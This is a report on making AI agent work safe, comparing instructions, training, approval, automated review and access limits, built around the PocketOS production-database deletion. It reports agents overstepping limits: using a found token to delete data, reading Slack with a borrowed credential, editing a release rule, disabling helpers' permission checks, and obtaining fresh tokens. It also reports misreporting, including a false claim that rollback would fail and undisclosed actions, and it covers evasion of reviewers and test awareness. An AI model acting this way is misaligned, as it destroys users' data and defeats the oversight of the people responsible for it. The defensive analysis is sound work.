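# Making dangerous AI agent tasks safe: redesigning the environment or restricting the agent

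## A deleted database and two ways to prevent the next one

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a database client or an email service. A tool call is a request for another program to do something, such as run a command, change a record or send a message. Companies now let agents work directly on servers, files and customer accounts, so an agent that gets a fact wrong may delete a database, not just write a wrong sentence as a chatbot would.

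There are two broad ways to make such work safer. Restricting the agent makes harmful actions rarer, either by shaping what the agent chooses to do or by blocking some of what it tries. Redesigning the environment leaves the action available but changes its effects, so that an error does little harm or somebody can undo it. Most real systems do both, and people disagree mainly about which to rely on more for a given task. In an incident from April 2026, the hosting company involved was at the time offering the same destructive operation in two forms, only one of which could be undone.

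### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Like many software firms, it had a production system, which held live data and served real users, and a separate staging system, a similar setup where developers try changes first. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging. Crane described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he wrote a day later, when he still believed the data was gone.

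The agent ran into a credential mismatch. A credential is a secret, such as a password or token, that a program presents to show it has permission to do something. The agent tried to fix the mismatch itself instead of reporting it, by deleting a volume, the block of storage where a database keeps its data.

To do that, the agent needed a credential, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. The credential was a token for Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to the company. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also gave authority over everything else in the account. The agent used the token to send a single request with the volumeDelete operation and the identifier of one volume. Railway's API accepted the token and, in nine seconds, deleted the volume, which held the production database.

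Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage that one wrong action could do. Crane had assumed that a mistake with the domain token could at worst break a web address. In fact, it could also delete the company's live data and, as far as Crane could tell, the backups too, because Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume. Crane called this "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". The newest backup he could find was three months old.

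On Saturday morning, car rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment processor, kept billing some of the newest customers even though they had no account in the restored database.

The data came back on Sunday. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), both sides agree that the restoration took about 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in contact. Crane had posted a public alert to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion. Most of the damage occurred in the roughly two days between the alert and the restoration, when a usable copy existed but nobody at PocketOS could see it or restore from it.

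### What the written rules did

Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules meant to prevent actions like this. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against guessing and another that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", and explained how the deletion had broken them. It also wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

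Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence about why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible account of almost any action when asked. It is better evidence that the model had access to the rules, which Crane confirms match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. Crane was paying for what he describes as the best model on sale.

Taken literally, the second rule did not cover this case. It concerned commands in git, a program that tracks versions of source code, and the storage volume was deleted through a web request. A human colleague would surely have understood that the rule's intent applied here too. Anyone who writes rules for an agent faces this difficulty, because there are many destructive commands and the rules may omit the one the agent runs next.

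A single incident cannot show how often such rules fail, because people do not publicize the deletions that agents never attempt. In the PocketOS case, however, these rules were the production database's only protection against a mistaken plan. Once the agent issued the request with a valid token, no other check applied.

### One operation, two recovery windows

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, gives the company's side. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour recovery window, during which they could undo the deletion. There was no recovery window when a customer, script or agent sent the same deletion through the API.

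Railway's documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the operation would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) described nearly the same accident in *Postgress volume lost*, a request for help on Railway's support forum. A database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted one through the API to clear the conflict, but it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". At least one of Cooper's staff therefore knew that such a deletion was possible when he told Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

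The forum post's writer describes the deletion as their own doing and doesn't mention an agent. A missing undo is dangerous whether a person or an agent makes the mistake, so adding one helps both.

Abdelwahab attributes the gap to the API's history. Its users were mostly automated pipelines that build and release software, and they relied on the API to run any operation requested with a valid token. Railway's fix kept that behavior. As of *Changelog #0288*, published a week after the incident, a deletion sent through the API is a soft delete, in which Railway marks the volume as deleted but keeps the data for 48 hours. The company also began delaying deletion of the backups.

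The two accounts differ on whether those backups were ever gone. Crane believed that Railway had destroyed them with the volume. Abdelwahab said that the API call had only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any of their own. The recovery supports Railway's main point, that a copy survived, but it doesn't show that customers can count on one. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway's current guide for users of the Postgres database, says that if a volume or project is deleted, only the copies customers have exported themselves survive.

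The accounts also conflict over tokens. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, by environment or by resource. That was too strong. Abdelwahab points out that Railway already offered tokens confined to one workspace or one project, and even to one environment such as staging, and that Crane's had the widest scope available. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to too much access. On operations, though, Crane had a case, and still does. Railway's *Public API*, the current reference page, has three kinds of token that a customer can create in the dashboard, and they differ in where they reach. None of them is for domains only. (A fourth route, for outside applications, does carry permissions that the user approves.)

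Later changes have mostly concerned supervision. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) says that since November 2026 administrators can see and revoke every token belonging to a workspace, which previously only a token's creator could do. The company also sells a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators forbid other members from taking certain actions. Railway's *Guardrails* page covers three such policies, on public web addresses, network proxies and the sources of deployed code, but none on deletion.

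The new 48-hour window lets customers recover deleted volumes, but it covers less than the announcement might suggest. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked the forum for help in May 2026 after replacing a database volume by mistake. The user was told that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a volume that had been wiped and was still in place. The same month, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command run inside the database had erased a company's bookings and financial records. The customer cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. A forum member explained that the safeguard did not apply because the volume was intact and working as expected. Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not reverse changes to the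 data inside it.

A subtler problem is that users may not know the window exists. In August meirelon reported, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, that deletions through the API and the command line returned a success message but left the volume in place. The volume was in its 48-hour window, which the message did not mention. The customer tried five different ways of deleting it before learning this. An agent reading the same output could easily do the same, or look for a more forceful command.

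### Three places to intervene

The case has three separate points at which somebody could have prevented the lost weekend, and they call for different kinds of measure.

One place to intervene is the agent's choice of action. Training, written instructions and requests for approval are meant to make the agent less likely to choose a destructive action, or to give a person the chance to veto it. PocketOS had written instructions, and they failed. After the incident, Crane mainly demanded a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. This also restricts the agent, but it does not depend on the model following a rule.

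Another way to prevent this is to limit what the agent can reach. If the token on Crane's machine had worked only for staging, the agent could have made the same bad decision and Railway would have refused the request. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each credential only the access its job needs. It is harder to apply than it sounds. When critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. Crane never meant the agent to have the token, but an agent that can read files on a developer's machine can reach whatever the credentials in those files unlock.

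The 48-hour window changes the effect of the deletion. If the API had already had it, the agent would still have chosen to delete the volume, used the same token and received the same success message. PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane, who noticed within minutes, could have restored the volume from a link in an email.

Shaping an agent's choices restricts the agent, and changing the effects of its actions redesigns the environment. Limiting the agent's reach does some of both. It is meant to restrict the agent by blocking certain actions, and it also blocks legitimate tasks that need the same access. But the limit sits outside the model, in the token or the server, and holds whatever the model outputs. In this report, "access boundaries" means technical limits of this kind, such as a narrow credential or a sealed-off machine, as distinct from instructions and undo mechanisms.

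Crane and Railway chose different measures from this list. Crane wanted confirmation before destructive operations, narrower tokens, and backups stored somewhere else. Railway let the API keep accepting deletions without confirmation but delayed when they became final. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". One advantage is that automated pipelines keep working as before, whereas texting a person for confirmation would have stopped every script that deletes a volume for good reason.

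To compare such measures it helps to write the risk down. If an agent carries out *n* tasks, each with probability *p* of a destructive error, and each error costs *C*, then the expected loss is

*n* × *p* × *C*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year, one in 5,000 ends in a destructive error, and each error costs $50,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Better instructions that halve the number of errors would save an average of $50,000 a year, and so would a recovery mechanism that halves the cost of each error. But a small firm may reasonably care more about the size of the worst single error, because that error could bankrupt it.

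An undo changes *C* in a particular way. Let *q* be the probability that someone notices the error and reverses it within the recovery window, and let *r* be the cost of doing so: some downtime, an hour of someone's attention. The expected cost of one error is then

*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *C*.

The result depends on *q*. At PocketOS the whole product stopped working and the founder knew within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have made *q* close to 1. If the agent had instead altered a few hundred old reservations that nobody would open until the summer, the window would have closed long before anyone looked.

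## Restricting what the agent chooses: instructions, training, approval and review

An undo mechanism reduces the harm an error causes, while restrictions on the agent's choices are meant to reduce *p*, the chance of an error. Written instructions and training influence which action the agent proposes. Human approval and automated review happen after the agent proposes an action and before a computer carries it out.

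### Instructions

An instruction is text in the model's input, alongside the user's request, the contents of files and the output of earlier commands. The model processes all of this text before each action, so an instruction can affect any step. But other text in the input can outweigh it, and no separate program checks whether the agent complied.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his project's live database, Fortune reported. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", during which nothing in production was supposed to change, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. In many software teams, a freeze is a setting in the release system, which rejects changes until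 someone lifts it. Lemkin's freeze can't have worked that way, or the agent's commands would have failed.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. This second error lowers *q*, the chance of a timely undo, because a user who believes such a message may never try one. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

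Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan, all of which are changes to the product rather than to the wording of the agent's instructions.

Still, clear instructions work far more often than such incidents suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated hacking exercises where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when the task description did not mention the internet, the agent took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, the agent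 did so in 2 of 500 runs, a reduction of about 97%. The model often suspected that the environment was simulated, so neither rate can be applied directly to real work, but the difference between them is still informative.

### Training

Training changes the model, so it affects every task, including those no one has written a rule for. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and adjust it so that the behavior they reward becomes more common. But the model practices only on situations its developers thought to include.

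A mild request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a command that permanently deletes files. OpenAI noticed that the models behind Codex, its coding agent, attempted destructive actions more often when they came across edits the user had made during the run. Discarding unfamiliar changes quickly returns files to a known state, but it may also erase hours of someone's work.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a second model playing the user, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). While the agent worked, the simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's own. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert the user's edits during the run. OpenAI also added an instruction to the product telling the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

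To see whether this had worked, OpenAI built a test of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, scored 0.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, halving the gap to a perfect score. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, gives the score before those two as 66%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released a month later, scored about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex, at 0.86.

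OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long run while leaving the user's work intact. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.18 for preserving the user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.08, even though it had been trained with the simulated user. OpenAI then trained its agents on this kind of task too, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53. So the earlier training had taught the model to leave the user's edits alone as they appeared, but not to work out, hours later, which changes were its own.

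### Error rates in newer models

OpenAI has since tested a wider range of mistakes. In one set of evaluations, agents worked in realistic messaging, email, sales and project management applications. The tasks contained traps, such as ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, though each had a safe route to completion. OpenAI ran every model with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. These are some of the results OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, as rates of misaligned outcomes:

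| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but hardly changed Astra's, apparently because training had already given Astra most of what the policy adds. The zero in the bottom row is encouraging for concerns about deleted databases, although a finite set of tests cannot show that the action never happens. Most of the remaining cases are payments and disclosures, which a rollback cannot undo.

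Those tasks were deliberately difficult, so OpenAI also estimated how the models would behave in ordinary use. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models produce a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded each ending for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4. A 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor gave a 3 to 73 of Sol's endings (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%), and it gave neither model a 4.

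One of Astra's 34 flags resembles Jer Crane's case at PocketOS. A user had asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another case, a rule allowed production releases only from the main branch of the code, and the agent edited the release script to make an exception. The total number of less severe flags fell from Sol to Astra, but flags for credential searches, like the one that led to the PocketOS deletion, became more frequent.

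How far to trust the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore does not explain the gap, though unstated suspicion could explain part of it.

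Not every new model has been an improvement. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reported that OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's intended successor after the model acted without the user's permission in internal tests and did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), notes that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores pessimistically, arguing that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them.

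Anthropic found one kind of overreach by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the model, identifies this as launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Though rare, this is a problem for the controls discussed next, because a helper without permission checks can act without asking for approval.

### Human approval

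Requiring approval means that the software pauses before a risky action and shows it to a person. This only reliably blocks the action if the software enforces the pause, because an agent that is merely instructed to ask first may not wait for the answer. OpenAI reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

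When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and that they gave each one less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic saw this effect, which engineers call approval fatigue, within weeks.

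If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would have approved just as many, so the 93% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. The share of harmful requests that people approve would settle the question, but it is much harder to measure because nobody labels those requests at the time. What people do to escape the prompts is better evidence of fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI staff and other Codex users who switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write standing exceptions that are much too broad. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which leaves little to approve because a Python script can do almost anything.

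Even a person who pays attention sees only the proposed command and has to work out its effect. If Cursor had asked Crane to approve the deletion at PocketOS, the request would have shown little more than the operation's name and a volume's identifier. Crane might have stopped at the word "delete", or he might have made the same assumption as the agent and approved the deletion. This is even harder for people who aren't programmers. Anthropic decided not to rely on such approvals in Cowork, its agent for office work, because it couldn't expect users to judge shell commands.

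Experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise in another way. They approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often mid-task. This saves their attention for runs that are visibly going wrong, but it doesn't protect against a single bad request, such as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

### Automated review

Another model can review the agent's requests if people tire of reading them. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, works with a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, the software sends the request to a second agent. This reviewer considers what the user asked for, the surrounding context, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or denies the action. It can approve a risky action that the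 user has explicitly requested. If it denies an action, it gives its reasons so that the first agent can look for a safer route. The software stops the run after repeated denials.

A separate model is used as the reviewer because it has no task to finish. Training pushes the working agent to finish its task, and an approval step is an obstacle to that.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3, and it is hard to stay alert when so few need refusing; the reviewer denied only about one in a hundred.

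A low number of denials is a good sign only if the reviewer still catches dangerous actions. Real traffic contains too few of these to measure this, so OpenAI generated synthetic cases of overeagerness, where an agent goes beyond what the user wanted. The cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of them. To measure how often the reviewer wrongly denies acceptable actions, OpenAI ran it on real requests from its own staff's sessions in March 2026. The reviewer allowed 99.1% of the requests that users had approved.

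These numbers can be used to estimate roughly how many dangerous requests the reviewer misses. Suppose that all 7 denials were correct and that the reviewer also catches 90.3% of dangerous requests in real use. Then the 720 requests included about 7.75 dangerous ones (7 ÷ 0.903), and the reviewer missed about 0.75 of them. That is roughly 75 missed actions in every million. The true figure could be well above or below this, because synthetic cases may be easier or harder to recognize than real ones.

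Anthropic built a similar feature for Claude Code, called auto mode, to reduce approval fatigue. Anthropic says it catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviors before they execute. OpenAI's figure is seven points higher, but the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI's cases are artificial and come from three named categories, all at the edge of a sandbox. Anthropic gives a single number for overeager behavior, with no breakdown by type or seriousness, and the two companies may well define overeager behavior differently.

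The mix of cases alone can produce a gap of this size. A reviewer that catches 98% of flagrant violations and 75% of subtle ones would score 91% on a test set with 70% flagrant cases and 83% on one with 35%. OpenAI's results show the same effect. Its reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks across three categories in which outside text tries to hijack the agent. When OpenAI counted every category, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the score dropped to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that denied everything would catch 100%.

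A catch rate doesn't capture every failure. The reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, where the agent can still ruin the files it is working on. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is no defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The agent may also try to get around a denial. In an OpenAI test that began just after one, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, while Astra never did.

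### Why rely on the agent's judgment at all

The case for restricting an agent's choices is strongest where redesigning the environment can't make the task safe. A recovery window doesn't help once a customer has read an email, and a staging environment can't stand in for a real journalist who has to be contacted. If an agent must be able to send messages or pay invoices, a wrong one can only be prevented before it goes out. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into technical boundaries, but it accepts that it must rely on defenses in the model where defenses in the environment aren't available.

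Restricting what the agent chooses is also quick to deploy. Railway had to change its API before deletions through it became recoverable, and that change didn't affect the other services its customers use. A company whose agent uses fifty outside services cannot persuade every supplier to add an undo, but it can write one confirmation policy right away and revise it quickly. OpenAI made this easier by training GPT-5.4 to follow whatever confirmation policy the developer supplies, whereas earlier models had a single policy built in. Good judgment also extends to commands nobody listed, such as the web request that PocketOS's rule about git left out.

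Finally, the protection tends to improve with each generation of models, without burdening users. The rate fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra without anyone redesigning an email system. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models are also better reviewers, both at spotting risk and at working out what the user meant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls the model's alignment the "primary lever" against misbehavior and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct, which is a reason for caution about relying on reviewers indefinitely.

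### Low rates and large numbers

The usual reply is that a low error rate still means many errors when agents take millions of actions. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 severity-3 flags. According to the news report *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitor reviews tens of millions of agent interactions. An interaction may be smaller than a task, but the total would still be large under any reasonable conversion.

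Most of those flagged actions would not be disasters, however. Reading Slack messages with a borrowed token is a serious breach of trust but may destroy nothing. Suppose a firm gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year, and one severity-3 action in 50 causes irreparable damage. The firm should expect about six severity-3 actions a year and has roughly a 12% chance of at least one irreparable loss. Some firms would accept that, especially if their employees do no better. At the same error rate, a hosting company with a thousand such customers would see about 125 irreparable losses a year, which is a strong reason to build a way to undo agents' actions.

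The reply also applies to controls in the environment, since most of them sometimes fail too. If one error in twenty goes unnoticed until after a 48-hour window has closed, many errors will remain at scale. The large numbers are a reason not to depend on any single control. If a reviewer caught 90% of Astra's errors, independently of the agent's own mistakes, the 630 flags per million tasks would fall to about 63.

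The reviewer's independence is doubtful, because the reviewer is also a language model, often from the same company, and judges the action partly from the same conversation. A reviewer with the same information as the agent at PocketOS could easily have made the same wrong guess and approved the deletion as routine cleanup. Such mistakes also repeat, because thousands of customers run the same model and it is likely to misread similar situations in similar ways.

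The other difficulty is that people give safer agents more to do. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of a failure (*p*), while the potential damage from one (*C*) keeps growing. If *n* and *C* rise faster than *p* falls, the expected loss, *n* × *p* × *C*, goes up even as every new model does better on the tests.

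## Limiting what the agent can reach: permissions, sandboxes and read replicas

An access boundary has to hold even when the agent makes a bad decision and the reviewer approves it. Microsoft came to rely on such boundaries after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Its engineers now assume that the agent will eventually do anything the environment permits, either because somebody tricked it or because it made a mistake by itself. A boundary caps *C*, the damage an error can do. If an agent can reach only a test database, that database is the most it can destroy, however bad its reasoning.

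### Least privilege

Least privilege can limit which operations a credential allows, which resources it works on and how long it lasts. A credential can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another. For example, a token that works only in staging may still be able to delete anything there. The PocketOS token allowed a broad range of operations on a broad range of resources.

A short-lived credential limits how long access lasts. A program requests a new credential when a job begins, and the server rejects it after, say, an hour, so a copy forgotten in a file soon stops working. Expiry offers little protection against errors during the job, since a deletion takes seconds.

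Expiring credentials can also backfire by leading an agent to obtain new ones for itself. This happened without any attack in an early Microsoft test, when the agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a site that stores source code, expired mid-task. The agent read its own program's source, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for reuse.

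Microsoft let the agent use credentials without holding them. When a tool such as git prompts for a password, it receives a meaningless string, which Microsoft calls a handle. The tool's request then passes through a proxy, a relay between the agent's machine and the network. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now running, that the call is allowed to perform that operation at that destination, and that the handle hasn't been used before. It replaces the handle with a real credential only if all three checks pass. A handle for changing one code repository therefore doesn't work on another, and an agent that saves a handle in its notes can't use it later.

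An agent shared by a team needs a further limit. If it works with an administrator's permissions for everyone, a junior employee can have it do things they could not do directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Before the model starts work, Microsoft uses the requester's role to decide which tools, memory and credentials the agent gets.

The right scope for these restrictions is hard to know in advance. People use agents partly because an agent can find its own route to a goal, and nobody can list every permission that route will need. Under Microsoft's current rule for production, the agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and cannot delete. Microsoft acknowledges that this rule treats restarting a spare test machine the same as restarting a critical one, and is building a system that would also consider the target of an action and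 the evidence for taking it.

### The operating-system sandbox

Credentials control access to remote services, while an operating-system sandbox usually controls access to files on the agent's own machine. Programs open files and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox attaches rules to a program, and the kernel blocks requests that break them. Many sandboxes also hide the machine's other running programs, so the agent can't stop them or read their settings.

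A sandbox's rules also apply to any program that the sandboxed one starts. In Codex, these include the package managers and test runners that the agent launches, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. This makes a sandbox much harder to evade by accident than a filter that scans commands for dangerous words. A filter that looks for "rm", the Unix command for deleting files, will miss a Python script that deletes the same files, whereas the kernel receives a request to delete a file in both cases.

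Codex has three main settings. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual choice for local work, it can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands, with the network off unless the user enables it. The third setting, "danger-full-access", removes the file and network limits. Users can also set finer rules. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets the agent write to two project folders, blocks it from reading files ending in ".env", where developers often keep passwords, and allows network access only to named addresses.

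### Anthropic's three designs

How tight the boundary should be depends on what the agent is for. Anthropic has built three versions.

In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container is a closed set of files and processes within a larger machine, and this one lasts for a single session. Because the agent can't reach the user's computer, its worst mistake in the container is to ruin some scratch files, but it also can't repair a program on the user's laptop.

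Claude Code works inside a local sandbox on the user's machine, where it can read files and write within the project folder but has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% because the agent no longer needs permission for each routine step. A developer would therefore have more attention for each remaining prompt. The figure measures interruptions, not how many accidents the sandbox prevented. The protection can still fail, because a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and a tired user can still click through a prompt for a dangerous one.

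Anthropic runs code for Cowork, its office agent, in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user picks a folder to share, and the rest of the real computer is invisible from inside the virtual machine. Passwords also stay outside. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside, and no component could grant an exception. This was safe, but if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working agent. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. Corporate security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

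Cowork can share a folder in three ways: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third option suits a job such as summarizing a folder of contracts, where the agent has to add files but has no reason to delete any. It probably doesn't protect everything in the folder, since an agent that can write to a file can usually overwrite its contents.

### Read replicas

Many agents that work with a company's database only need to answer questions about it. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that writes to production. A company can provide this access through a read replica, a continuously updated copy of the database that accepts queries but rejects writes.

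The original database is called the primary. In Postgres, the primary records every change in a log before applying it to the stored data. It streams this log to the replica, which applies the same changes in the same order. Users and agents can query the replica, but its data changes only through the log. If they send a command that would alter a record, the replica returns an error.

Suppose a car rental firm asks an agent for last month's revenue, and the total looks too high because a faulty import has duplicated 300 bookings. The agent tries to remove the duplicates with a DELETE command, but gets the condition wrong, so the command matches all 40,000 of the month's bookings. The command would erase them all on the primary, but on the replica Postgres rejects it with the error "cannot execute DELETE in a read-only transaction". The agent can then write a query that counts each booking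 once, as it should have done at the start.

This works only if the agent has no other way in. An agent that also holds a password for the primary might take the error to mean that it had connected to the wrong server, and run the same command on the right one. The account on the replica should be a limited one too, because an administrator can promote a replica, turning it into a writable database. (Operators do this when a primary fails.)

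A read-only account on the primary would also have blocked the DELETE, but the replica has two advantages. A clumsy query that scans the entire database slows down the replica instead of the customers' bookings, and the replica blocks writes even if someone has set the account's permissions incorrectly. However, the replica is less flexible. Postgres replicas don't allow even temporary tables, which some reports use for intermediate results.

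Replicas also run behind the primary. This delay, called replication lag, is often under a second, but it grows when the primary produces changes faster than the replica can apply them. If the primary writes 50 megabytes of log per second for ten minutes and the replica applies 40, the replica has applied only the first eight minutes of changes, so its answers are two minutes old. That hardly matters for a monthly report, but it matters a good deal if the agent checks whether a customer has paid and another program uses the answer to decide whether to send a payment demand.

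A read replica still exposes confidential data, because it holds the same names, addresses and payment records as the primary database. An agent that can query these records can put them in a report or send them to an outside service. To prevent that, the firm has to limit which tables and columns the agent's account can read, or where the agent can send data.

A replica does not replace a backup. If an employee runs a faulty DELETE on the primary, the deletion enters the log and the replica repeats it, usually within seconds. A replica helps when the primary's disk fails or somebody deletes its storage volume, because neither event enters the log. So a replica on a separate volume could have survived the kind of deletion that hit PocketOS, but it would have copied the one docrocket-mad reported, where a command inside the database erased the records. Some teams keep one replica an hour or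 more behind, which gives them that long to notice a bad command and stop the replica before it runs the command too.

### The file deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, several developers wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had deleted files or data they needed. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* collects three cases. Matt Shumer, a tech investor and founder, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac after the agent ran "rm -rf", which erases files without moving them to the Trash. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a production database, and his screenshot showed the agent's explanation that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Joey Kudish also lost files but had backups.

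Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, replied on 16 July in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions happened most often in full-access mode, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review switched on. The model tried to change the $HOME variable to set up a temporary directory, then deleted $HOME by mistake.

$HOME is an environment variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder. Programs look it up to find where to store their settings. A developer who wants a clean test can point $HOME at an empty temporary folder, run the test and delete the folder afterwards. This can go wrong if the change applies only to the command that made it. If the cleanup then runs as a separate command, $HOME has its usual value again, and deleting $HOME deletes the user's documents, photographs and code.

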